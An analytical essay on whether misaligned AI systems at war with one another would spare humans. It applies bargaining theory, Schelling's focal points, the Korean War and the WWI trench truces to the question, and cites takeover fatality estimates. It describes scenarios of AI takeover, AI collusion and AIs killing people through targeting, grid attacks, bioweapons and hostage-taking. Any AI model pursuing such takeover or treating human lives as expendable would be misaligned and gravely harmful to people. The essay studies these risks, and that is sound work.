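# Would Warring Misaligned AI Systems Spare Humans? Limited War, Tacit Bargaining and the Protection of Bystanders

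## The question: several AIs at war and humans in between

In a limited war, each side chooses not to use some of its weapons or to attack some targets or places within its reach. The United States and China fought one in Korea in the early 1950s. Their soldiers killed each other on the peninsula, but neither government tried to conquer the other's territory. Restraint means holding back even when the weapon or target would bring an advantage. Political scientists have studied for decades when human enemies show restraint. Whether warring AI systems would show it too, and whether that would make people any safer, is a newer question. Nobody can settle it by observation because no such war has happened.

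In this scenario, several AI systems have roughly equal power, and eight billion people live among them. Each system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and humanity at large do not want it to pursue. The systems' goals also clash, because any energy, chips or land that one system takes is unavailable to the others. No court, police force or government has authority over them, a condition that political scientists call anarchy. Such systems could arise from rivalry between states. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), governments will demand AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems will probably come from states that want more international influence. If two rival states each build such a system and lose control of it, those systems will be the first two parties to the conflict.

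### Why capable agents would fight at all

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational enemies don't avoid this loss by agreeing beforehand to the settlement that a war would leave them with. Anarchy explains why nothing prevents them from fighting, but not why they would fight when they would lose less by making a deal.

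In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein works through the arithmetic of this bargaining model. Two parties, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d of the pot. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than war. The two war values add up to 1 − d, so the range of splits that both sides prefer to war has width d, and the model implies that the most destructive wars should be the easiest to avoid by bargaining.

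That conclusion depends on both sides agreeing on p. Suppose each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no split of a pot of 1 can give both sides that much. They can't simply settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can get a better deal by exaggerating them. Fearon calls this private information with incentives to misrepresent, and it is one of two explanations for war between rational parties that he finds convincing.

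The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but neither can trust the other to keep it. Preventive war is the classic case. A declining power might accept today's terms if it could be sure they would last. But its rival will be stronger next year and can demand new ones, so the declining power attacks while it still has a chance. Fearon also accepts, with less conviction, that war can result when a prize can't be divided. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems as well. Two countries could toss a coin for a holy site, for instance, but the loser would then have no reason to give way rather than fight.

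Goldstein writes about war between AIs and humans, but much of the analysis also applies to AIs fighting each other. Their abilities are hard to measure, they would use weapons with no track record, and their power could jump when a new round of training or self-improvement succeeds. Sudden jumps threaten a bargain more than steady growth does, because rivals can adjust the terms step by step when power shifts slowly. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power, such as an agreement about who may build the next large data centre.

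The model applies only to parties that can hurt each other. Goldstein excludes the case of humans who step on ant-hills, because conflict does the stronger side almost no harm once the gap in power is wide enough. AI systems of equal power therefore have reason to bargain with one another, but little reason to bargain with humans whom they far outmatch.

### Would better bargainers avoid war?

One might expect very capable AIs to solve these problems, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, has examined whether they would. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. It defines conflict as costly when every party would have preferred some other possible outcome. To private information and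 commitment problems it adds a third cause, miscoordination, in which peaceful solutions exist but the parties fail to settle on the same one.

Two AIs might miscoordinate because they are good at making binding commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before either sees the other's move. The demands add up to 120%, even though neither AI is lying or mistaken about the other's strength.

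The case for optimism is that AIs have tools no human government ever had. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it until the rival understands what it would do, though the rival would still have to verify that the copy is genuine. Two AIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why this might not be enough. Building more transparent successors takes time, and an AI that does this may fall behind a rival that does not. AIs may also be able to start a ruinous war before they can inspect and redesign minds, in which case early AGIs would bargain about as badly as people do. And some facts about a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too difficult for anyone to compute or verify. They add that more credible commitments can make matters worse, because an agent that can bind itself to carry out a threat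 has more reason to make one.

An AI's preferences also affect whether it would settle or fight. A spiteful agent counts a rival's losses as gains, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful or unforgiving that it would lose nothing by going to war. Milder versions are easier to imagine, since training that rewards a system for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well, favours hurting them. Even mild spite shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

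Even so, the theory does not predict war. One remedy in DiGiovanni's agenda is for AIs to agree in advance that, if talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt such methods without human help, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. War between capable AIs therefore remains possible, and the danger seems greatest early on, when the systems are strong enough to do great damage but cannot yet understand one another.

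### How such a war could kill people

An AI might deliberately target people for military reasons. As long as human engineers run, repair and guard a rival's data centres, killing them weakens the rival. People might also build new competitors. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if humanity has just built one superintelligence, it could build another, and that getting rid of people may be easier than guarding against whatever they build next. Biological weapons would probably not affect machines, so in a war among AIs they would be useful only against humans.

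Many more people could die without being targeted. *The Polarity Problem*, which compares a world of several superintelligences with a world of one, warns that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long and fruitless AI warfare. AI systems run on electricity, so power stations and transmission lines are among the first things an enemy would want to hit. The same lines supply water pumps, hospitals and refrigerated warehouses, so an attack meant only to shut down a rival's computers could also starve a city.

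War also makes speed matter more. An AI trying to outproduce its rival may take farmland, fuel and water because it needs them this month, or may let its industry ruin the climate because cleaner industry is slower. In peacetime an AI loses almost nothing over the long run by waiting a few days, but in a war those days may decide who ends up with most of the resources.

Hostage-taking works differently, because the victims have to stay alive for a while. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that a misaligned AI could seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems. Threatening people this way could clearly put pressure on a human government, but it would work on another AI only if that AI gives some weight to human lives or depends on someone who does. An AI that cares a little about people could therefore give an indifferent rival a reason to threaten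 them.

### What the forecasts say and what they assume

The claim that war among AIs is the main danger to human survival comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI models from human feedback. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. He ranked conflict between powerful AI systems as "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover". He argued that an AI society as a whole gains almost nothing by destroying the human habitat, but a single AI can gain a great deal by moving a couple of days faster than a peer. He ranked second the deaths caused during the takeover itself by AIs too weak to win without threats or killing, and third, AIs whose particular preferences are incompatible with human survival.

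Christiano also admitted that he had not thought about the matter much, and Soares disagreed with him. Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and he traced the disagreement to how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive lead. If it is easy, the war is short or never starts, and the outcome depends on the winner's goals. Christiano's argument applies if it is hard, because several AIs then remain in contention.

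In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then living will die, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. Takeover here means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. Death includes changing someone without consent into a very different person. Extinction means that every human dies within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

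The largest part of the extinction figure, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion that makes the Earth unlivable. AIs that actively want people dead add about 4 points, and killing during the takeover adds about 5. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the numbers are best read as one informed person's guesses.

These estimates also cover AI takeovers of any kind, including by one AI or by many that get along, rather than war between AIs specifically. Greenblatt's relative optimism rests on the view that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a faint motive to do so would usually be enough. One exception is when several AIs are locked in an industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by sparing people. By that reasoning, more people should die in a war between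 AIs than in the average takeover, but Greenblatt gives no separate estimate for this case.

### Peace, kindness and restraint

Discussions of this subject easily run together peace among AIs, kindness towards humans and restraint in war. Each can exist without the others.

Peace among AIs, in the sense that they do not fight each other, can be very bad for people. Two AIs might divide the planet by treaty, keep to it, and cover their halves with factories until nothing else can live there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, in which AI systems cooperate when they should not, as a separate failure from conflict and miscoordination. Much of the research on bargaining between AIs aims at peace in this sense, and its success would still leave people exposed to treaties like this one.

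Here, an AI is kind if it gives some weight to human lives for their own sake. Two mildly kind AIs can still go to war over the other things they want. People might also be kept alive for reasons other than kindness. Thompson (2025) models selfish superintelligences that live off human output, and finds that competition among them makes them treat people better, because mistreated people can flee to a rival. But the model covers competition short of war. In a war, a population that works for one AI is an asset that another AI may want to destroy.

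An AI that cares nothing for people and is trying to destroy its rival might still leave cities alone if it both expects the rival to do the same and expects to lose something if the arrangement breaks down. Such an arrangement is a norm, a shared rule that each party keeps because it expects the others to keep it and to respond to breaches. A sparing norm would be a norm among warring AIs against killing humans or destroying what humans need to live.

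### Two questions in one

A norm of sparing humans could exist only if warring AIs would observe some limits and those limits would cover humans. Game theory helps separate these two conditions. A game is any situation in which what each party gets depends partly on what the others do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own goals. Goldstein offers the following payoffs for a choice between total and limited war, which apply equally well to two AIs, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

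| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **A fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, one in which both sides limit the war and one in which both go all out. If B limits the war, A gets 0.4 by limiting it too and 0.3 by going all out. If B goes all out, A gets 0.1 by doing the same and 0 by limiting the war. Both sides prefer the limited war, but distrust may lead them into the total one. Which equilibrium they reach may depend on a focal point, a solution that stands out to all parties so that each expects the others to choose it. They may also reach neither. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni avoids assuming that AIs will reach any equilibrium, since each has to commit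 while unsure what the other will do.

Restraint becomes much harder to sustain if the side that wages total war against a restrained enemy receives 0.5 instead of 0.3. Total war is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and the only equilibrium gives each side 0.1 when both could have had 0.4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If there is a way out, it is to play more than once. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice each round and remember what happened, so a side that gains by breaking restraint in one round can lose more in later rounds when the other side retaliates.

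So limits on fighting can sometimes make sense even for enemies with nothing in common but the war. But the table contains no payoff for humans, who are bystanders in this scenario. They belong to none of the warring sides, and their deaths are not in themselves a loss to any side. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's chip factories alone and keep the agreement for years, while still fighting over the land where people live.

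## How enemies settle on limits without talking

Governments at war leave some weapons unused, even though they rarely negotiate over which ones. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this can happen in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), an article that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A limit works only if each side recognises it and goes along with it. Schelling argued that enemies can arrive at such limits by tacit bargaining, in which they communicate incompletely or not at all and make proposals through what they do and what they leave undone. His later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), adds that a limited war can be as savage as any other inside its limits. The two sides are bargaining over how they fight as well as over who wins.

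### How one limit wins out over the others

Two enemies may both prefer fighting under some limit to fighting under none. They could spare certain cities, give up certain weapons or fight only in certain places, but each side would prefer the limits that hurt its enemy more. In peacetime they would negotiate, but in war they may have no way to communicate, may not trust the messages they receive, or may fear that an offer to talk will look like weakness. One side may even want to prevent any understanding, because an enemy that expects an unlimited war has more reason not to start one.

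Without talking, each side has to guess which limit the other will pick and pick the same one, knowing that the other is doing the same. Schelling compares this to a couple who lose each other in a department store and have to think of a place so obvious that both will go there. He tried similar puzzles on a few dozen people, a sample he called unscientific. When he asked them where and when they would meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

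Enemies also want different meeting places. In another of Schelling's puzzles, each player commanded troops on a map and wanted as much ground as possible without a clash. Without talking, each had to draw a line to mark the ground they would take, and the two sides would fight if their lines overlapped or left a wide gap. Most players on both sides drew their line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. Even if the river favoured one side, the other side could not do better with a different line, because no other line would have occurred to both.

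Warring AIs might well be able to talk, but Schelling thought that focal points matter even then, because open negotiations also tend to end at round numbers, equal shares and old borders. A side that makes a concession needs an obvious place to stop, or its rival will expect it to keep retreating. Talking would give two AIs more limits to choose from, but they would still have to settle on one.

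### Why the lines are all-or-nothing

Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which the European armies of the Second World War did not use against each other. "No gas" left nothing to work out, while allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where, against whom and after what warning. A rule allowing some gas might have been fairer to one side or the other, but enemies who couldn't talk would probably have guessed different rules. The same goes for nuclear weapons, because once some bombs are allowed, there is no obvious reason to stop at ten rather than eleven.

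Enemies can also wear away limits of degree through steps too small to trigger the response that a defender has threatened. *credible commitments*, a text on deterrence hosted by the University of California San Diego, calls these steps "salami tactics". If the United States had threatened nuclear war over an invasion of Western Europe, the Soviet Union could have begun by sending military advisers to East Germany, which nobody would have called an invasion.

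Salami tactics, which wear down a limit through small violations, don't work against an all-or-nothing line, because the first step across it is plainly a breach. But this also makes the line fragile. One nuclear bomb on one bridge might do little damage, but it would show that nuclear weapons are no longer ruled out, and a second target would be almost as tempting as the first. Schelling suggests that enemies keep such rules partly because, once they break one, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening. Fear of punishment also helps, though it depends on both sides recognising a breach.

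### Which lines held in Korea

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South, and ended in a ceasefire in July 1953. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) describes it as a civil war that quickly became an international one. The United States fought for the South and China for the North. Schelling called it the only modern case of a large, open limited war between the organised armies of East and West. The table lists the main limits, mostly from his account.

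| Limit | Who held back | How they showed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bombing of China | United States | Its bombers stopped at the Yalu, a river that is also the border | Held |
| No nuclear weapons | United States | It used none, of any size, on any target | Held |
| No attacks on bases in Japan or ships at sea, and no bombing of South Korea | China and North Korea | They left these targets alone, apart from firing on ships from the shore | Held |
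| No crossing of the 38th parallel, the line between North and South | Neither side at first | The line was on everybody's map | Both sides crossed it in 1950, but it later helped to fix where the fighting settled |
| No combat between Soviet and American forces | Neither side | Both kept the fighting secret | Broken, but the war stayed limited |

The sides conveyed most of these limits by conduct alone, but Washington stated at least one openly. On 27 June 1950 President Truman ordered that neither the Chinese Communists nor the Nationalists on Taiwan should attack the other. According to Alexander's *The Korean War*, Secretary of State Dean Acheson feared that letting the Nationalists strike first would bring China into Korea. The nuclear limit covered use but not threats, and the United States used nuclear threats to press China to stop fighting (Arms Control Wonk, 2017).

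Tacit bargaining failed on the most important question of 1950, which was whether China would stay out of the Korean War. China entered to stop American forces from conquering the whole peninsula. The United States and China had no direct relations at the time. In *A New Perspective on the Korean War*, North reviews a book by the political scientist Allen Whiting, who saw the war as a warning about failed communication. Whiting believed that aggressive public statements by Americans had an important effect on China, and that the White House's later denials did little to undo it.

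The secret air war is harder to fit into Schelling's theory. Soviet fighter regiments flew from Chinese airfields in Manchuria, and American pilots first met their MiG-15 jets in November 1950, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* recounts. Soviet pilots fought Americans for two years. American officials knew this and helped to hide it, according to Arbitter's (2020) *Book Review* of political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), treats secrecy as a way to create lasting limits. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* summarises the argument that hiding an intervention keeps hawks at home and abroad from demanding escalation, and that the other side can take the secrecy as a sign that the intervention will stay small.

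Crossing one of the clearest lines of the Cold War did not lead to a general war, because neither government chose to treat it as a breach. An AI that is not accountable to a public would lack the usual motive for secrecy, but it could still ignore a breach it would rather not respond to.

Korea is also weaker evidence for tacit bargaining than it seems, because American restraint had other causes. Gibby, in *National Policy and Military Strategy*, stresses the pressure from America's allies, who desperately wanted to avoid a wider war. Warring AIs might have no such allies. Schelling thought his theory showed where to look for a limit, but not how likely enemies were to find one.

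### How confident a side has to be

A focal point helps by making each side more confident about what the other will do. We can use Goldstein's payoffs for limited and total war to calculate how confident a side must be for limiting the war to be its better choice. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side goes all out, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

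Let q be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. A can then expect:

- from limited war, 0.4q;
- from total war, 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), which equals 0.1 + 0.2q.

Limited war is at least as good when 0.2q is at least 0.1, so A should hold back only if it thinks q, the probability that B will hold back, is at least 0.5.

If the payoff for surprising a restrained enemy rises from 0.3 to 0.38, total war is worth 0.1 + 0.28q, and A will hold back only if q is at least 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium and the best outcome for both sides, but a one-in-five chance that the rival won't hold back is now enough to make A choose total war. When the payoff reaches 0.4, the required probability reaches 1, and at any higher payoff the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

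The threshold also depends on how much a restrained side loses when its rival attacks all-out. If the restrained side gets −0.1 instead of 0, the threshold in the original game rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If a first strike could disable a rival's data centres, both the gain from a surprise attack and the loss from suffering one would probably be larger.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters that a limit is prominent. Suppose B is 90% likely to want a limit, but three limits look equally plausible and observing the wrong one is as bad as observing none. A then has only a 30% chance of matching B, which is below even the original game's threshold of 0.5. If one limit is prominent enough that a willing B would choose it 90% of the time, the chance rises to 81%, well above 0.5 but just below the higher threshold of 0.83.

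B is doing the same calculation about A, so each side also has to believe that the other is confident enough. Evidence from current AI systems gives some reason to doubt that they would believe this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on games that included two stag hunts. By the calculation above, a player should cooperate in the first only if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, and in the riskier one only if it thinks its partner is at least three-quarters likely to. The models differed in how they cooperated, depending on provider and generation, so an AI could not safely assume that a rival from another developer would be as willing as it was to risk cooperating.

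### Would "no humans harmed" make a good line?

In some ways, a rule to spare humans would suit enemies who cannot talk. It is short and all-or-nothing, and it appears often in the human writing that AI systems are trained on. Schelling counted the distinction between combatants and non-combatants as a conspicuous one, and the difference between a person and a machine is at least as plain. The rule also has a long written history in the laws of war. Schelling observed that in the Second World War, a country that wanted an understanding with its enemies but could not negotiate had to accept whatever convention was available or do without.

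People could propose a limit themselves. Schelling imagines two passengers on a plane, one of whom remarks casually that the highest hill below would be a good place to meet. If they later have to parachute out separately, both will go to the hill, even if the second passenger hates climbing, because it is the only proposal either has heard. Human law and human writing about AI could supply such a proposal for two AIs that need to settle on a limit quickly.

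Warring AIs probably couldn't keep human deaths at zero, because a large war would kill some people on its first day, if only by accident. "No humans harmed" would then become "not many humans harmed", which, like "some gas", sets no clear limit. Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside cities, where there may be no obvious way to attack them without mass casualties. The shared power grid blurs the rule further. If an AI cuts its rival's power and hospital patients die two days later, it is unclear whether it has broken the rule or made an ordinary military strike.

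Some breaches would be hard to detect. Beijing would have known within hours if American bombs had fallen on Manchuria, but an engineered epidemic might pass for a natural one, and a famine can have many causes. In Korea both governments knew about the Soviet pilots and chose to ignore them. An AI can't choose to ignore a breach it hasn't noticed, and it can't easily prove its innocence of a breach it didn't commit.

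Narrower limits look more promising. "No biological weapons" is as simple as "no gas", and AIs fighting each other would give up little by accepting it, although secret use would be hard to trace. "No nuclear weapons" has decades of precedent. A geographic boundary might be the easiest to monitor. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war between AIs and humans could centre on its borders. A war between AIs might similarly centre on data centres if they were far from any city. But each limit protects people only from what it covers, so AIs could respect all three and still let a continent starve.

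### Would AIs notice the same lines?

Which focal point stands out depends on who is looking. Schelling admits this, noting that only a mathematician would expect to meet another at the centre of gravity of an irregular shape. A critic at the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argues that he forgot it when he wrote about force. Schelling assumed that if America destroyed a quarter of Hanoi and left the rest standing, the North Vietnamese would understand the message, and the critic thinks this assumption led him to conclusions that were "dead wrong". Schelling's own theory gives reason to expect trouble with that signal, because destroying a quarter of a city differs from destroying a third only in degree. But the objection applies to other kinds of signal too, and two AIs with alien goals might have less in common than Washington and Hanoi did.

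The usual reply is that today's AIs learned from much the same human text, so the same things should stand out to them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 20 models, using 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one, players choose between Saturday night, Monday morning and three other times. Players score only if they give the same answer as an unseen partner. The measure of success is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random guessing therefore scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

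Seven of the stronger open models, pooled together, roughly matched people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed with each other more. Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.50 on the Nottingham ones, while Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. People scored 1.85 and 2.18.

Asked to match a partner on one of five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given a list of years, many models passed over 2000 and picked 1979 because it was the only prime. More reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often produced long rationales and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. If that carries over to stronger systems, greater intelligence alone will not lead two AIs to see the same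 option as obvious.

Aharon and colleagues also ran a game closer to a territorial dispute. Two players who can't communicate each assign every disc on a board to one side or the other. If they agree on a disc, the side they named gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Pairs of people earned 51.5 points in total. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-oss-120B earned about 61, because the model played much like a cooperative player who gives each disc to whichever side is closer. Two players who each claimed everything would have lost 41.6 points between them. The result is encouraging, but neither player could gain by a surprise attack, and the models were open models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

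These experiments support the reply only in part. Models do find common ground without talking, most reliably with others of their own kind, but what stands out to them is not always what stands out to people. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of humans brought the matching score below that of humans alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. When the models were prompted to answer as a local person would, their choices came closer to human ones, but warring AIs would have no one to prompt them. They would need to agree only with each other, and the limit that seemed obvious to both might be one that no human would have thought of and that leaves every city open to attack.

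## What keeps a limit in place once it is found

Two AIs that have settled on a limit still need a reason to keep it, since breaking it will often bring an advantage and no authority will punish them. Governments at war are in the same position. The political scientist James Morrow, in *Order within Anarchy* (2014), argues that the laws of war work only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them because it expects to do worse by breaking them. Parties usually expect this because of reciprocity, in which each side answers restraint with restraint and a breach with a breach.

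### What a breach has to cost

The standard model of reciprocity is a prisoner's dilemma played many times. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a version in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) in which each side gets 3 points per round if both keep the limit and 1 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a side scores higher by breaking the limit, whatever the other side does.

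Suppose instead that the rounds continue with no fixed end, and that each side threatens permanent retaliation: after one breach by its rival, it will never hold back again. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number from 0 to 1 for how much the next round counts compared with the present one. A side facing this threat can then expect:

- from holding back for good, 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ);
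- from a breach now, 5 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A side that breaches the limit gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.5, those later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to exactly the 2 points gained.

The discount factor δ reflects both patience and the chance of another round. If each round has a 60% chance of being the last, δ can't be higher than 0.4, and even a perfectly patient side will break the limit. A known final round is worse, because nobody can punish a breach in it. Both sides will therefore break the limit in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

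A high δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to go all out in every round, neither gains by holding back alone, so endless total war is also an equilibrium. In a review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the economist Ken Binmore points out that game theorists knew this by the early 1950s. Their result, the folk theorem, describes all the outcomes that repeated play can sustain, of which there are a great many.

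### When a breach is a mistake

Permanent retaliation deters well, but a single accident ends restraint for good. A milder strategy, tit for tat, starts by holding back and then copies the other side's last move. It won Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies submitted by social scientists. The table shows what happens when A breaks a limit by mistake in round 2. Each cell gives A's move first and B's second.

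| Round | Both play tit for tat | B ignores a single breach | B answers once and A accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold, hold | hold, hold | hold, hold |
| 2 | breach, hold | breach, hold | breach, hold |
| 3 | hold, breach | hold, hold | hold, breach |
| 4 | breach, hold | hold, hold | hold, hold |
| 5 | hold, breach | hold, hold | hold, hold |

Under tit for tat, the mistake leads the two sides to take turns breaching the limit indefinitely. Each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 it could have had. If the side whose turn it is to hold back also breaches the limit by mistake, each will copy the other's breach from then on, and both will get 1 per round.

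Ignoring a single breach ends the cycle of retaliation at once, but a rival can exploit this by breaking the limit every other round, which earns it alternating payoffs of 5 and 3, an average of 4. Retaliating once avoids this problem, provided that A recognises its own mistake and accepts the punishment. Retaliation dies out if each reply does half the damage of the one before, so that a breach that does 8 units of damage brings replies of 4, 2 and 1, but it escalates if each reply does more damage than the last.

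Mild punishment also deters less. Against tit for tat, a side can break the limit once, accept one round of retaliation and then return to restraint. That earns 5 and then 0, compared with 3 and 3 for holding back throughout, so the breach is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5. This raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.67. Two AIs that expect accidents must therefore choose between a threat that deters better and one that allows restraint to survive a mistake.

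### The truces in the trenches

Some soldiers in the First World War kept limits of this kind against their generals' orders. Tony Ashworth, a sociologist, reconstructed how they did it in *Trench Warfare 1914-18* (1980), using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions and some French and German material. Large battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat. Between battles, soldiers had some choice about how hard to fight, and in many sectors they settled into an arrangement known as "live and let live".

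Axelrod relied on Ashworth's evidence and added the game theory. He treated the players as battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each had a short-term reason to shoot to kill, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came. But the lines hardly moved, so the men opposite would still be there the next day to shoot back.

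The war began in August 1914 with bloody, mobile fighting, and the truces appeared after the armies had dug in. Some grew out of mealtimes, when parties on both sides fetched rations after dark. By November, one British unit's ration party had grown so used to the quiet that the men laughed and talked on the way back. In some places heavy rain stopped the shooting, and the soldiers did not always resume it when the weather cleared. In one sector, snipers left the hour from 8 to 9 in the morning for "private business" and did not shoot at places marked by a flag.

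Commanders soon stopped truces that soldiers had arranged by shouting or signalling, court-martialling several men and punishing whole battalions. Tacit arrangements were harder to suppress. In the summer of 1915, a British soldier observed that the road behind the German trenches must have been crowded with ration wagons and that British guns could easily have shelled it. The gunners mostly left it alone because the Germans could have cut off British rations in return.

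Both sides took care to show that they were holding back by choice. German snipers showed their accuracy by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When one side went too far, the other often hit back two or three times as hard. One British officer wrote that his men used rifle grenades only when the Germans became particularly noisy, because the Germans fired back three for every one.

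Axelrod suggests that replies on that scale usually didn't set off endless escalation because the side that had started the exchange may have accepted the larger reply without trying to outdo it, and because many shots missed. The truces also survived the rotation of troops. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements.

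The artillery was a weak point because gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry and so had less reason to keep the peace. Infantrymen greeted the gunners' forward observers by asking them not to start trouble, and German infantrymen gave theirs any delicacies they could spare. Many guns ended up firing at the same target at the same time each day, which looked like aggression to headquarters but harmed almost nobody. One British evening shell was so regular that some Germans crawled out just before seven to watch it burst.

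Raids destroyed the system. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the men there. Until then, soldiers had been able to fake aggression. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. But nobody could fake a raid, which produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the next attack would come. Headquarters also decided the scale of the retaliation, so the soldiers could no longer let the fighting die down. The British command had begun raiding partly to show the French that it was doing its share, and had not intended to end the truces.

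The generals did not want a truce. For them the war was close to a zero-sum game, in which every loss to one side is a gain to the other, and the Allies expected equal losses to exhaust Germany first. This limits what we can learn about AIs from the trenches. An AI that directs its own machines is in the generals' position, and machines that do not mind being destroyed have no reason to make a truce of their own.

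### Did the soldiers need a threat?

Critics dispute Axelrod's premise that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* that they generally were not, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. If so, shooting at a quiet enemy was worth less than 3 in the payoffs above, and the soldiers would have preferred peace even without the threat of later punishment. The economics blog Marginal Revolution endorsed the objection in *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005). Gelman has since noted in an article at Good Authority that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in a 1986 review.

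Gelman's explanation is simpler, and it fits the fact that generals had to force their men to be aggressive. It explains less well why soldiers answered a breach by sending back three grenades for one, or showed off their marksmanship on cottage walls. Men whose only concern was to avoid drawing fire would have done neither. Perhaps self-preservation gave the soldiers a reason to stop shooting, and fear of retaliation then deterred those who had something to gain by starting again, such as the gunners. If so, reciprocity mattered less than Axelrod thought.

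Other critics accept that reciprocity mattered but doubt that it took the form of tit for tat. Binmore objects that a tit-for-tat player starts out peacefully and the soldiers did not, so this explanation assumes what needs explaining. He adds that the strategy's fame rests on weak evidence. When another researcher replicated Axelrod's simulated evolution of strategies, tit for tat ended up with only a little more than a sixth of the population. In later, longer simulations, the winning strategies began by trying to exploit the other side and cooperated only after meeting resistance. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that snipers and artillery occasionally attacked and the other side retaliated, yet these exchanges stayed under control, whereas plain tit for tat would have kept them going.

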